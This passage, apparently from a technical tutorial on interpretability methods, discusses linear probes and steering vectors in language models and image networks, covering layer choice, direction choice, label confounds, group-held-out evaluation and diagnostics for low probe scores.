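| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

Truthfulness and sentiment both stay highly decodable up to layer 28, but steering for truthfulness has almost no effect at that layer, while steering for sentiment works better than at any earlier layer. A likely reason is that late steering towards positive sentiment can raise the probability of positive words directly, whereas to favour a true answer the model may need later layers to combine the signal with the relevant facts. The researchers limited the strength of steering by how much it changed predictions on unrelated text. In this model the limit was looser at layer 28 than at layer 4, so a strict limit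 is unlikely to explain why steering for truthfulness stops working.

The best direction can differ too, even within a layer. The study compared directions of the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where Σ is the covariance within the classes. A very large λ gives the difference of means, and a smaller one gives less weight to noisy dimensions. In every combination of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction changed the answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did.

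In the earlier example with one noisy dimension and one quiet one, the best probe gave the noisy dimension almost no weight. But turning a typical negative example into a typical positive one requires changing both dimensions by the same amount.

A change made to a layer's activations can also fade before it reaches the output. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered at a single layer where probes worked well, and the model's behaviour did not change. Probes at later layers detected the change at first, but it disappeared within a few layers. Steering across a range of layers did affect the output. Probing the layers after an intervention can therefore show whether the change was removed or persisted without affecting the output.

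### Do the labels measure the concept?

A label's name can describe a broader concept than its examples represent. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* labels a question "unknown" if none of a model's six answers was correct. Between 68% and 92% of the positive examples, depending on the model, were questions the model had declined to answer. The difference of means therefore mostly separates declined questions from correctly answered ones, and may reveal little about wrong answers.

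The circuit-tracing study found similar problems in its own probes. Its "reasoning" examples came from one question dataset and its "recall" examples from another. One feature behind the reasoning probe responded to choices such as "formal or casual", which are common in the first dataset's questions, and appeared for 71 reasoning prompts and no recall prompts. The most informative feature for sentiment responded almost identically to positive and negative reviews and seemed to detect that the text was a film review.

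Careful pairing of examples reduces such leaks but may not remove them. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) had a language model write pairs of short texts with the same sentence structure, only one of which expressed a concept such as ambition. A probe on the average of Llama-3-8B's token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, detected ambition with 87% accuracy. A probe on the last token at layer 15 did only slightly better, at 91%. The researchers' test with randomised labels gave about 50%, but such a test cannot detect this kind of leak.

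Abdelwahab and colleagues also ran their probes on 50 stories in which only two of 32 sentences expressed the concept. The last-token probe's score rose during those two sentences, while a probe on the running average of all tokens so far failed to track them. They take this as evidence that the model represents more than which words are present. But averaging over a whole story dilutes a concept expressed in only two sentences, so averaging the word embeddings within each sentence would be a fairer test of how well the words alone indicate the concept.

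The choice of dataset also matters in image networks. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied methods that explain a classifier's decisions through labelled concepts. Explanations of the same classifier changed greatly when the concept labels came from a different set of images. Many of the concepts were also harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. The researchers recommend using probe images that resemble the network's training data. Repeating a layer sweep on a second dataset shows whether the preferred layer for a concept is specific to the first dataset.

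### Holding out whole groups

A random split puts examples from the same person, topic or source on both sides, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test. Holding out entire groups removes that advantage. Suppose a researcher collects comments from ten forums, and some forums are much more toxic than others. Fitting the probes in both ways might give these AUROCs:

| Layer | Random split | Forums held out |
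|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 26 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

With a random split, layer 26 looks better than layer 12 because its activations make the forum's topic easy to decode, and topic predicts toxicity. In a new forum, topic no longer predicts toxicity, and layer 12 is the better choice. A similar reversal occurred with the Waterbirds photographs, where an earlier layer worked better than the last one when the backgrounds changed.

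The held-out groups should match the suspected shortcut. Holding out authors does not help if the probe relies on the forum. The researcher also needs to hold out whole groups when choosing the layer. If they choose it on a random split and use new forums only in the final test, the test will give an accurate but low score for the wrong layer.

Researchers can't run this test on some datasets. In the circuit-tracing study, all the reasoning questions came from one dataset, so holding it out would have left no positive examples for training. To run the test, the researcher would need both reasoning and recall questions from each source.

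Another common problem is having too few groups. Nolting and colleagues also probed for sex in images of 13 polar bears from several zoos, two of which had only females. When they held out one bear at a time, the probe could still identify a zoo from its background. Holding out a whole zoo gave a perfect AUROC of 1.0, but the test set contained only two bears. A probe with no information about sex would rank one male and one female correctly half the time, and the researchers treat the result as preliminary.

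### What can explain a low score?

A low score has several possible causes besides absence, and different checks can separate them:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear encoding | Fit a probe with a hidden layer, and give it a control task | The score rises much more on the real labels than on the random ones |
| Wrong token | Probe later tokens and the average | The score is high elsewhere in the same layer |
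| Too few examples | Refit on a quarter, half and all of the data | The held-out score is still rising |
| Penalty too strong | Try weaker penalties | The training and held-out scores both rise |
| Unsuitable labels | Describe the concept in another way | The new labels are easy to decode |

Lee and colleagues list several concepts that researchers have found in nonlinear form. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, a linear classifier can identify each one perfectly, because a straight line can separate any one day from the other six. But a linear regression that predicts the day's number from 1 to 7 from the same activations would reach an R² of only 0.66, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but six apart in number.

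A gap between a linear and a nonlinear readout does not always show that the encoding is nonlinear. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a nonlinear probe recovered every answer to a set of geography questions from Gemma-2-2B's activations, while the logit lens, a linear readout, recovered only 28%. The logit lens applies the model's output weights to an earlier layer without fitting them to that layer. An ordinary linear probe might find the answers in a different direction, so researchers should try one before calling the encoding nonlinear.

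A good probe can also score lower when it is applied to tokens it wasn't fitted to, since a direction that works at the end of an answer may not work in the middle. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, probes fitted to the last token detected truthful answers with AUROCs of 0.957 to 0.969. Applying the same directions to every token and keeping the highest score lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10.

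When data are scarce, a positive control shows whether a probe could have succeeded with so few examples. The researcher picks a concept known to be decodable at the same layer and fits a probe to the same number of examples. If that probe also fails, the low score on the new concept is only weak evidence that the layer lacks it. For a more precise test, the researcher adds a known shift to the activations of half the examples and varies its size to find the smallest shift the probe can detect.

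The L2 penalty may also explain why some probe scores fall with depth, possibly including those in AlphaZero's late blocks. Refitting the probes with a weak penalty and enough data would test this.

If the score stays low after all these checks, the result still applies only to the probes that the researcher tried. An intervention can test whether the location carries information that those probes missed. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ only in the concept, copies the whole activation at the probed location from the first run into the second, and continues the second run. If its output changes to match the first run's, the location carried information about the difference in a form that the network could use.
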